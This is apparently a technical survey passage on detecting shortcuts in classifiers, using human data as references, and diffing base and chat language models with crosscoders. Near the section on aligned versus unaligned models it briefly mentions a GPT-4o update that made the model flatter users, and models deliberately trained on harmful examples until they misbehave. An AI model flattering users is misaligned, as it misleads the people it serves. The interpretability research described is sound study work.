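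Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, used TRAK to find hidden groups without a second algorithm. Their method, Auto-D3M, splits the photographs in each class into two groups using the first principal component of one algorithm's attribution vectors, which are TRAK's version of datamodels. It then removes the training examples that most harm the worse group. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 57.9% to 81.0% on Waterbirds and from 45.9% to 83.8% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour.

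Residual datamodels seem to have had less influence than the attribution methods they are based on. Shah's (2025) MIT thesis, *ModelDiff*, covers the same three case studies.

### Using a classifier's errors

A cheaper way to find examples where a shortcut fails is to look at a classifier's mistakes. Liu and colleagues' method, Just Train Twice (JTT), does this in two stages:

1. Train an ordinary classifier for a limited time and collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
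2. Train a new classifier on the full training set, with each of those examples repeated many times.

The first classifier tends to learn the easy cue before the exceptions, so the exceptions make up a large share of its errors. On Waterbirds, it misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. This group made up 19.1% of the errors but only 1.2% of the training set.

The table gives accuracy on the worst group in each of four datasets. Group DRO is a method that uses a group label for every training example.

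| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

JTT still needs some group labels to choose its settings, such as how long to train the first classifier. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, accuracy on the worst group fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both lower than with ordinary training. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled photographs were enough to avoid this drop.

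The sensitivity arises partly because a first classifier trained for too long memorises the exceptions and leaves no errors to collect. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) also lists such overfitting as a way JTT can fail. In Jain and colleagues' tests, JTT reached only 63.6% on Waterbirds.

A model can also make errors for reasons other than a failed shortcut. Waterbirds on water were 2.4 times as common among the errors as in the training set, even though the background matches the bird. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the data. Repeating these examples still helped, since leaving them out lowered accuracy on the worst group by six points.

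### Training classifiers to disagree

JTT has no cue-related errors to upweight if the cue never fails in the training data. Suppose every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier could use the animal and another the background, and both would label every training image correctly.

Lee, Yao and Finn (*Diversify and Disambiguate*, 2022) deliberately train both kinds of classifier. Their method, DivDis, uses one network with two output layers, called heads. Both heads must classify the labelled training pictures correctly, but their answers on a second, unlabelled set should be statistically independent. A person then labels a few pictures on which the heads disagree most, and DivDis keeps the head that gets more of them right.

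Independence works better here than maximum disagreement. Suppose the unlabelled collection has four pictures, one of each animal on each background. An animal head and a background head agree on two of them, and knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. A head that always gave the opposite of the animal head's answer would disagree on all four, but it would still be using the animal.

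To test DivDis, Lee and colleagues removed the 240 exceptions from the Waterbirds training set. DivDis got 82.4% right on the worst group, compared with 34.8% for a pair of ordinary networks. But on the original CelebA data it reached only 55.0%, far below JTT with well-chosen settings. DivDis also requires unlabelled pictures in which the cue fails. If all the cows in those pictures stand on grass too, nothing in training pushes the heads to separate animal from background.

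### Detection without group labels

Jain and colleagues point out that the problem has no general solution without any information about groups. Any imperfect classifier has zero accuracy on a group made up only of its errors. Methods that work without group labels must therefore assume something about what a shortcut looks like.

Kumar assumes that a classifier's predictions change more easily on photographs that don't fit the spurious cue. The method blurs each training photograph and flags it if a fully trained classifier's prediction changes. On Waterbirds, it flagged about 70% of the photographs with mismatched backgrounds, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. A second round of training that gave more weight to the flagged photographs raised accuracy on the worst group from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups.

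Kumar proposes that the classifier memorised the exceptions one by one. A simpler possibility is that blurring removes the bird's details and leaves the background colour, which then determines the classifier's answer. In either case, the test works after training has finished, when JTT would find few errors. But the evidence comes from one dataset and one random seed, and 293 of the 462 flagged photographs had matching backgrounds.

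*ShortcutProbe* (2025) takes examples from different classes that a classifier puts in the same class and searches for features they share. For example, if a classifier labels a landbird on a lake as a waterbird, the feature it shares with real waterbirds may be the water.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and looks for a spurious factor in the main directions of change. The method's mathematical guarantee holds only under certain assumptions, including that the correlation isn't a natural one. In practice, a person must still inspect the directions and judge whether they are spurious.

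Correcting a shortcut usually takes more information than detecting one. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), all but one of the correction methods require group labels.

### When both models use the same shortcut

Cross-model residuals do not reveal shortcuts that both models use, just as they did not reveal the dark photographs in the invented gym example. If two bird classifiers both rely on the background, both models' activations encode water, so the fitted map predicts a water concept well in either direction and leaves little of it in the residual. ModelDiff has the same weakness because its projection removes any dependence on the lake photographs that the two algorithms share.

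Shared shortcuts are probably common. Lee and colleagues' pair of ordinary networks got only 34.8% right on the worst group, where guessing would get 50%. Using a few labelled examples to choose the better of two such networks raised this only to 36.0%. Training the same kind of network twice evidently didn't produce one that used the bird and another that used the background.

Models of different sizes can share a cue. Shah and colleagues found that adding a face to an image raised confidence in "landbird" for both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 when the models were pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers could easily have missed this cue if they had compared only those two models. They found it only because they compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch.

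### Choosing a reference model

It is therefore better to compare models whose training data differ in the suspected cue. To examine a classifier trained on Waterbirds, a researcher could train a second network of the same design on photographs in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. The Waterbirds classifier would be the reference model, and the second network would be the predicting model. A concept with large residuals would be a candidate shortcut.

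Balancing the data requires knowing the cue in advance. Using a model trained on data from an unrelated source avoids this requirement, but that model will differ in many other ways, as in the experiment that added cars to the bird photographs. It may also have learned the same shortcut. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) raises this objection to an earlier method that compares text datasets. The method assumes that at least one dataset is free of the cue, which is rarely true if the people who wrote the examples followed similar instructions.

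*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes OSCAR, a method that uses a balanced reference. In one test, the suspect model learned to recognise blond hair from photographs in which 99.5% of the blond people were women and 99.5% of the others were men. The researchers also trained a baseline on more balanced data and a third model to predict gender. For each model, they ranked image regions by their importance to its predictions.

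OSCAR then uses the baseline's ranking to predict the suspect's ranking in one regression and the gender model's ranking in another. If the two sets of residuals are correlated, the suspect differs from the baseline in the regions that matter for predicting gender. The correlation was 0.96 for a ResNet-50 and fell as the researchers made the suspect's training data more balanced. Achara and colleagues caution that the baseline may also rely on shortcuts.

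Their results also suggest that residuals computed from activations can miss a difference in how much two models rely on a cue. A linear classifier could read gender from the last hidden layer of both models, scoring 0.982 for the suspect and 0.972 for the balanced baseline, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A map fitted from the baseline's activations would therefore probably predict a gender concept well, and the residuals would be small even though the suspect relied on gender much more. The pink square was easier to detect because the second network had kept almost no trace of it that a linear classifier could read.

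A shortcut can also show up as missing features. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on skewed and clean data. Early layers contributed to the shortcut mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and late layers by losing the intended features. So in the last hidden layer, it may be more informative to use the clean network as the reference model and look for concepts that the suspect network no longer represents.

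### Editing the suspected cue

The most direct test is to edit the cue, like painting the hands out of the barbell photographs. For Waterbirds, this means pasting the same bird onto a different background. Here are some invented results for one classifier:

| Probability of "waterbird" | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Waterbird | 0.55 | 0.95 |

Switching the background from land to water raises the probability by 0.40 for either bird, and switching the bird raises it by 0.50 on either background, so the classifier depends heavily on both. With a threshold of 0.5, it still gets all four pictures right, so worst-group accuracy would not reveal the shortcut. The test needs only one model, which makes it useful even when every available reference model has the same shortcut, but someone has to suspect the background first.

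Editing an image to add or remove a cue can also change other things. A yellow square looks quite different from a yellow bird, and it covers part of the picture. Adding a grey square of the same size instead would show how much of the effect is due to the yellow. It also helps to test both adding and removing the cue, because adding a face to the background may change a classifier's prediction even if the classifier doesn't need a face to make that prediction.

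For text, Ravuru and Srivastava automate the process with a method called UNMASK. A language model proposes patterns in the wording and writes each one as a short test that a computer can run. UNMASK keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appeared.

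An association between a word and a label does not show that a classifier uses the word. UNMASK therefore has GPT-4o remove the pattern from a sentence while preserving the relationship between the two sentences. A computer test confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning. UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut if the edits reliably lower the classifier's probability for that label.

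By this test, the language model BERT used nine of the ten patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava examined, while RoBERTa used six. Both had trained on the same examples, but RoBERTa was unaffected by patterns associated with contradiction that BERT relied on. But when a sentence contains several patterns, GPT-4o normally removes them together, so part of the effect measured for one pattern may come from another.

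A cue in the data doesn't always become a shortcut. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) pairs each of five kinds of sound with an irrelevant background sound during training. Four of the resulting classifiers did better when the background sound was present, but the dog classifier, whose background sound was a clock, showed no sign of using it. In UNMASK's test on film reviews, the classifier used none of the patterns associated with positive or negative labels, and retraining it to ignore them didn't improve it.

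## Using people or brains as the reference

A reference model may have learned the same shortcut as the model under study, so some researchers use people as the reference instead. They predict human choices, similarity judgements or brain recordings and look at where the predictions fail. The main complication is that human data are noisy. A trained ResNet gives the same coefficient every time it processes a patch, but a person may answer the same question differently from one day to the next, and two people may answer it differently.

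### The noise ceiling

Write a human response as $y = f(x) + \epsilon$, where $f(x)$ depends on the input and $\epsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A model that knew $f$ exactly would still have residuals with variance $\sigma^2$, so the highest $R^2$ that any model can reach is

$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f) + \sigma^2}$$

This limit is called the noise ceiling. If $f$ has a variance of 3 and the noise has a variance of 1, the ceiling is 0.75, and a model with an $R^2$ of 0.6 explains 80% of the variance that any model could explain. Researchers can estimate the ceiling by measuring every response twice. If the noise in the two measurements is independent and equally large, the correlation between them equals the ceiling.

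A single large residual suggests a real difference between model and person only if noise would rarely produce one that large. Averaging $n$ independent responses to the same input divides the noise variance by $n$, but it also hides lasting differences between people.

### Scientific regret minimisation

Averaging works badly when there are millions of different inputs and few responses to many of them. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) instead proposes training a flexible model on all the responses and using it as the reference model in place of people. Researchers compare a simple theory with this model rather than with the raw responses, and correct the theory where the two disagree. The theory predicts the flexible model's output directly, without a fitted map. "Regret" refers to errors that the theory could have avoided,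 since the flexible model shows that the response was predictable.

Let $g(x)$ be the theory's prediction. Its average squared residual against the raw responses is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y - g)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(f - g)^2\right] + \sigma^2$$

The first term is the theory's real error, and the second is noise. Researchers usually start with the largest residuals, which makes the noise a bigger problem. The most extreme noise values get larger as the number of inputs grows, so flukes fill the top of the list.

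With the flexible model's prediction $\hat{f}$ in place of $y$, the average becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{f} - g)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(f - g)^2 + 2(f - g)(\hat{f} - f) + (\hat{f} - f)^2\right]$$

Two terms that depend on the flexible model's own error, $\hat{f} - f$, have replaced the noise term. This error tends to shrink with more training data, because the model pools the responses to similar inputs, whereas $\sigma^2$ stays the same. When the two new terms sum to less than $\sigma^2$, the new residuals follow the theory's real errors more closely than the raw ones do. Nobody can check this condition directly without knowing $f$, so Agrawal and colleagues assumed that it held once the flexible model predicted people better than the theory did.

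The middle term is negative when the theory and the flexible model err in the same direction. Their shared error makes the residual smaller, so this method can miss that error, just as comparing two networks can miss a shortcut they share.

### Moral dilemmas

Agrawal and colleagues tried the method on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't save everyone. They used 15.2 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians. Their theory gave each kind of pedestrian a value and added up the values on each side. It also penalised a side that was crossing illegally or that the car had to swerve to save. The theory had 22 parameters, and the neural network that served as the reference had more than 3,000. The theory predicted better than the network on small samples but worse on large ones.

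The table shows the two dilemmas where the theory was furthest from the raw responses, followed by the one where it was furthest from the network.

| Dilemma | Responses | Would kill the humans | Theory | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people, or a dog and three cats | 649 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 16.8% |
| Two women crossing illegally, or a dog and a cat crossing legally | 924 | 5.1% | 59.1% | 25.8% |
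| A person crossing illegally, or an animal crossing legally | 2,541 | 30.1% | 69.9% | 27.2% |

The first result is almost certainly an error in the data. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants chose to kill the humans. Agrawal and colleagues call the result noisy, but random disagreement among 649 people would shift the percentage by only a point or two. A recording fault or a group of people answering together seems more likely. The equations above don't cover such faults, but this one had little effect on the network because the result conflicted with those of the other 44 dilemmas.

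The third dilemma exposed a flaw in the theory, whose penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in value between a human and an animal. The researchers added a rule that favours humans over animals whatever the signals show. They would have struggled to justify this rule from the raw residuals, because the largest of those supported the opposite conclusion.

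After four rounds of corrections, the theory's accuracy on held-out dilemmas rose from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's. Predicting the majority answer to each dilemma gave 80.4% accuracy. This figure is a rough noise ceiling, and probably too high, because it uses the same responses to make and score the predictions. The remaining 3.6-point gap may therefore be partly noise and partly effects that both the theory and the network miss.

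The corrections also suggested three new effects, which the researchers tested in preregistered experiments. When the alternative was to save a dog, participants saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other people, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant. Participants were also more lenient towards children crossing illegally without an adult, which three of four comparisons confirmed. Finally, when there was no crossing signal and the car was heading towards someone participants valued less, such as a man rather than a woman, they treated that person almost like someone crossing illegally. All four comparisons confirmed this. These experiments are much stronger evidence than the gain in accuracy because they used new responses.

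### Centaur as a stand-in for people

Few experiments have millions of responses to train a flexible model on. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained one model on 160 psychological experiments together. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on text versions of the experiments, which included more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than specialised cognitive models did in all but one of the experiments they compared.

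They then used Centaur for regret minimisation on an experiment with fewer than 100 participants. Each participant chose between two products that four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated as good or bad. DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, suggested that participants chose the product with more good ratings and broke ties by following the most reliable expert. They turned this strategy into a formal model and scored it with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures fit with a penalty for each adjustable parameter. The strategy's AIC was 181.7 and Centaur's was 72.5, where lower is better.

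Binz and colleagues looked at the ten choices that Centaur predicted well and the strategy predicted worst. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. They therefore replaced the tie-break rule with a weighted average of two scores. The first counts the good ratings, and the second gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

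Suppose only the best expert likes product A, and only the two worst like product B. The count is 1 for A and 2 for B, so the original strategy always favours B. The second score is 1 for A and 0.375 for B. If the average gives the second score a weight of 0.7 and the count a weight of 0.3, A scores 1 and B scores 0.7 × 0.375 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.86, so the new model favours A.

The new model had an AIC of 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's, and a person can still understand it. But the researchers measured the improvement on the same participants whose choices they had used to find it, and unlike Agrawal and colleagues, they didn't run a new experiment.

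In *Not Even Wrong*, cognitive scientists Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms. A theory of memory rules out some results, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones, whereas Centaur, they argue, could learn to reproduce almost any data with statistical regularities. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted human responses in economic games with 64% accuracy, but those of an artificial agent with 35%. This shows that Centaur, as trained, is specific to people, but it doesn't answer Orr and colleagues' point about what the same method could learn from other data.

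The lack of mechanisms matters less for regret minimisation, which needs only accurate predictions from its reference. A more relevant objection of theirs is that Centaur receives a text version of each experiment, while the original participants may have seen pictures or worked under time pressure. Binz and colleagues did not test people on the text versions, so a disagreement between Centaur and a theory could come from the translation into text. The risk is probably small for a table of product ratings and larger for a test of reaction speed. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* adds that judging a fine-tuned model requires carefully examining its training data.

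*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) relies on Centaur even more heavily. AI agents developed theories from experiments with 25 participants each, all simulated by Centaur. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people and found that such theories can generalise to humans.

### Predicting brain recordings

Brain recordings allow a comparison closer to RSVC because they capture the reference's internal activity. Brain-Score summarises how well each model predicts brain recordings in a single score, whereas *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines the prediction errors. The study used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity fast enough to follow single words. Eight people read one chapter of a Harry Potter book and four read the next, at one word every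 half second.

The researchers fitted a separate linear map for each 25-millisecond window after a word appeared. Each map used activations from a middle layer of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, to predict the signals from 306 sensors around the head.

Zhou and colleagues ranked the sentences by average squared error. They gave GPT-3, a later language model, samples from the 100 worst-predicted and the 100 best-predicted sentences and had it propose differences between the two sets. Another model checked each proposal on sentences that GPT-3 had not seen. Most of the top ten proposals concerned emotion, conflict or body language, one concerned characters interacting with their environment, and two concerned complex grammar. The researchers concluded that GPT-2 XL falls short in social and emotional understanding and in physical common sense.

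The evidence for the first area is stronger. The proposal about characters and their environment narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis with one person who listened to six stories. The themes were similar, but only one of the top ten proposals, about fiction and exaggeration, was significant.

Noise could also explain part of the pattern. The researchers combined recordings across people to reduce it, and they argue that the remaining errors probably reflect real divergence. But if emotional passages produce stronger or more variable brain responses, their squared errors will be larger even if the model represents emotion well. Estimating a separate noise ceiling for each type of sentence would test this. The spoken stories would suit this test because the participant heard each one at least twice.

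Zhou and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by fine-tuning one copy of GPT-2 XL on 33,400 questions about people's feelings and another on 16,100 questions about everyday physical tasks. Both copies predicted the Harry Potter recordings better than the original on most sensors from about 50 to 300 milliseconds after a word appeared, when the brain processes language. Outside this window, predictions got worse on almost all sensors. The errors also fell more for words in the relevant area than for other words, between 200 and 275 milliseconds for social words and between 150 and 225 milliseconds for physical ones. The fine-tuned copies were no better at modelling the rest of the book's text, so a general improvement in language ability doesn't explain the gain.

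Fine-tuning therefore closed only part of the gap during language processing. This result is stronger evidence for the researchers' explanation than the list of proposals is, but it comes from the same book that suggested the two areas.

### Vision models trained on human judgements

Researchers can compare a model trained to match people with the same model before that training. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) did this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, using a method called AligNet. AligNet relies on the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two.

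Human judgements are expensive to collect, so AligNet, like regret minimisation, uses a model as a stand-in for people. The researchers fitted a linear map from the representation of a large vision model to human choices on THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. The stand-in matched human choices on 61.7% of new triplets, where guessing gives 33% and the noise ceiling is 66.7%. The researchers then used it to label many ImageNet triplets and trained several other vision models to reproduce those labels.

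To see what had changed, they collected new judgements at three levels from 473 people. Coarse triplets mix very different categories, fine triplets stay within one category, and boundary triplets test where one category ends and another begins.

| Level | Agreement among people | Models before | Models after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Fine | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
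| Boundary | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% |

Some models score higher than the rate at which people agree with one another, which is possible because the two figures measure different things. If 70% of a large group pick the same picture, a single person agrees with the majority 70% of the time, but a model that always picks the popular answer agrees every time. The second column is therefore a useful yardstick but not a strict upper limit.

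The largest improvement was on coarse triplets. Before the training, one vision transformer placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds; afterwards, it placed them closer to other animals. The models' uncertainty also became more like people's. On coarse triplets, its correlation with people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5.

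A mismatch clearly remained on the fine triplets. Every aligned model scored 3 to 7 points below the agreement among people, and one DINO model scored 62.9% both before and after alignment. The true gap is probably larger, since a model that always gave the most popular answer would score above the agreement among people. One likely reason for the mismatch is that AligNet's training triplets always contained two pictures from one broad cluster and a third from another, so the models learned little from them about differences within a category.

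Muttenthaler and colleagues also asked people to judge cases where an aligned model and an unaligned baseline disagreed. Every participant agreed more often with the aligned model. Such judgements are useful in any comparison of two models because they can show which one is closer to people, while a residual shows only that the two differ.

### Dimensions that models share with people

Models can also overlap with people without being trained on human judgements. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 vision models on 22,248 pictures from THINGS. They split each model's table of similarities between pictures into 50 non-negative dimensions, much as RSVC splits activations into concepts. They defined a dimension's universality as how closely it matched its counterpart in every other model, averaged across models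 and corrected for chance.

Universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Here too the ceiling is below 1, because repeated runs on the same model don't produce identical dimensions. The median match between such runs was 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions reached only about 64% of the ceiling.

People could make sense of the most universal dimensions far more often than the least universal ones. Participants looked at the 64 pictures that scored highest on a dimension and said what the pictures had in common. They found no clear theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most universal ones. The most universal dimensions mostly grouped pictures by meaning, such as animals or food.

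Mahner and colleagues also found that the more universal half of each model's dimensions, used alone, predicted 42% of people's odd-one-out choices on THINGS, compared with 37% for the other half. Both figures are closer to chance (33%) than to the noise ceiling of 66.7% that Muttenthaler and colleagues report for THINGS, so the dimensions that models share are still a poor account of how people judge objects. The universal half also predicted recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques better than the other half did. Training on human similarity judgements made the dimensions more universal in eight of nine models.

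These results suggest that a concept found in only one of two models is less likely than a shared one to correspond to anything people perceive. It may still be an important part of the model's representation, because the less universal dimensions contributed as much to the models' similarity tables as the universal ones.

### What experts' annotations leave out

The network can also be the reference, with human knowledge used to predict its representations. The residual then contains what the network represents but people did not record. Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* to ask whether a medical model has learned something useful that is missing from experts' annotations.

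Ordinary regression can make a network seem to have found something new when the experts had recorded the same feature less precisely. Suppose the experts' record has a correlation of 0.7 with the feature. Regression removes only the part of the feature that the record predicts, which leaves $1 - 0.7^2$, or 51%, of the feature's variance in the residual.

The researchers' method, SCCR, uses a form of canonical correlation analysis to find the directions that the network's representation shares with the annotations. It completely removes every direction with a correlation at or above a threshold, such as 0.4, and leaves the others unchanged. SCCR therefore removes the imprecisely recorded feature but keeps a feature with a correlation of only 0.3, which ordinary regression would partly remove. Like the linear maps discussed earlier, SCCR can leave information behind in nonlinear form.

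In the main imaging test, the task was to tell malignant skin lesions from other skin conditions. Dermatologists had marked which of 48 features each picture showed, and the researchers withheld three of these features (crust, erosion and scale). After they removed what the network shared with the other 45, the remainder still helped with the diagnosis. It lowered the log loss, a penalty for giving the true diagnosis a low probability, by 0.073 in one training run and 0.051 in another.

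Part of this gain seems to come from crust. When the researchers added the true crust annotations back to the expert side, the gain shrank by 0.020 and 0.009 more than when they added shuffled ones, though the second figure could be due to chance. Most of the gain therefore remains unexplained.

On a separate collection of skin pictures, the remainder made the predictions worse, raising the log loss by 0.187 and 0.229. A spurious cue specific to the first collection could explain this, but so could differences in patients or cameras. A second imaging test, on X-rays of the heart's arteries, showed no clear gain beyond an outline of the vessels.

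The most convincing case uses hospital records instead of images. The task was to predict which patients would stop taking antidepressants, and the reference was a list of psychiatric codes chosen by clinicians. Adding what remained of the full medical record improved predictions at three hospitals that had supplied no training data. AUROC, the chance of ranking a patient who stopped above one who didn't, rose by between 0.023 and 0.048. A cue specific to one hospital would be unlikely to help at three others, so the clinicians' list probably omits something useful. The researchers have not identified what it is. Restoring a psychotherapy code they had left out of the list hardly changed the gain.

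## Comparing aligned language models with unaligned ones

Language models often come in pairs that suit this kind of comparison. A developer trains a base model to continue text, then trains it further to follow instructions, answer questions and refuse harmful requests. This second stage, called post-training, is meant to produce an aligned model. Researchers also create pairs by making a model less aligned, training a normal model on harmful examples until it misbehaves. Model diffing compares the internals of two such models to find what changed.

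The change that post-training makes may be easier to study than either model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that post-training uses far less computing power than the original training, so its effects should be limited in scope. A complete account of a chat model would have to include its knowledge of grammar and geography, most of which the base model has too. Earlier studies suggest that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing abilities, though Minder and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive.

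Diffing also doesn't require a researcher to know what to look for. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare it to reviewing software by reading the lines that changed instead of the whole program. They suggest diffing might have caught the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, although nobody tried it on that update before release.

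### Subtracting activations

A chat model starts as a copy of its base model, so unit 17 in one still roughly corresponds to unit 17 in the other. The simplest residual for an input $x$ is therefore a subtraction:

$$\Delta(x) = h^{\text{chat}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x)$$

where $h$ is a model's list of activations in one layer. The chat model is the reference model, the base model is the predicting model, and the map between them just copies each activation, so there is nothing to fit.

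Subtraction also keeps changes in a feature's strength, which a regression would remove by rescaling the feature. These changes could be a large part of what post-training does if it mostly adjusts existing abilities.

Cosine similarity can make the difference between an aligned model's activations and an unaligned model's look small. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on four separate tasks, including refusing harmful requests. The cosine similarity between the activations before and after training, which is 1 for identical directions, stayed at 0.96 or above. But two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.96 still differ by about 28% of that length.

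Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model to rewrite both sets of activations as features. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the activations in a late layer had a similarity of 0.960, but the features had a similarity of only 0.557. The autoencoder probably exaggerates the change somewhat, because it sets features below a threshold to zero, so a small change in the activations can turn a feature on or off. Features unrelated to the task changed too, so narrow training seems to have side effects.

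Researchers have tried several ways to make the difference readable. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, describes training a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two models' activations, so that its features describe changes rather than whole activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether a network that translates activations into sentences can also translate differences between activations. *Diff Mining* (2026) subtracts the two models' scores for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and lists the tokens that matter most to the fine-tuned model.

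Methods that subtract activations don't work directly on unrelated models. For example, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen have different units and split text into different tokens, so comparing them requires either a fitted map or a shared dictionary of features.

### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, with one shared dictionary. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in 2024. For each input, it turns both models' activations into a single list of coefficients $f_j(x)$, most of which are zero. Each feature $j$ has two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations:

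$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Here $b^{\text{base}}$ and $b^{\text{chat}}$ are constants. Suppose feature 40 responds to requests for dangerous advice. Its coefficient is large for such a request, and it adds $d_{40}^{\text{chat}}$ to the chat model's activations and $d_{40}^{\text{base}}$ to the base model's.

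If the base model represents nothing of the kind, $d_{40}^{\text{base}}$ should shrink to zero. The relative decoder norm therefore compares the lengths of the two directions:

$$R_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}$$

A value of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong in both models, and 1 means it appears only in the chat model. Minder and colleagues use a slightly different formula with the same range. They call a feature chat-only if its base direction is less than about a fifth as long as its chat direction.

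### Features that only seem new

The original crosscoder minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most coefficients at zero:

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j(x) \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \right)$$

Minder and colleagues trained such a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found 3,176 features that appeared to be chat-only. Most of them were not specific to the chat model, because the penalty had produced two kinds of artefact.

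**Complete shrinkage** removes a weak concept from one model. Like the lasso penalty in RSVC, this penalty lowers the strength of each rebuilt concept by $\lambda/2$, or sets it to zero if the concept is weaker than that. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a concept of strength 1 in the chat model is rebuilt at 0.8, while the same concept at strength 0.15 in the base model is set to zero. The concept then looks unique to the chat model even though the base model has a weaker version.

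**Latent decoupling** occurs when the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that always activate together, instead of using one feature with a direction in both models. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well. The penalty for the single feature, $f(\lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert)$, equals the penalty for the pair, $f\lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert + f\lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert$, so training does not favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

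To detect these artefacts, they fitted a regression with a single weight. It finds the multiple of a chat-only feature that best explains the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \right\rVert^2$$

Dividing the base model's weight by the equivalent weight for the chat model gives a ratio near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one. To tell the artefacts apart, the researchers ran the regression separately on the part of the base activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. A decoupled concept shows up in the reconstructed part, and a shrunken one in the missed part.

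The fix is to replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs, here about 100 per input on average. Nothing then pushes a useful direction towards zero, and the limit discourages duplicates because a pair of them takes up two places where one shared feature would take up one. When Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 features with the highest norm ratios from each crosscoder, the BatchTopK version had more that were truly specific to the chat model at every threshold they used.

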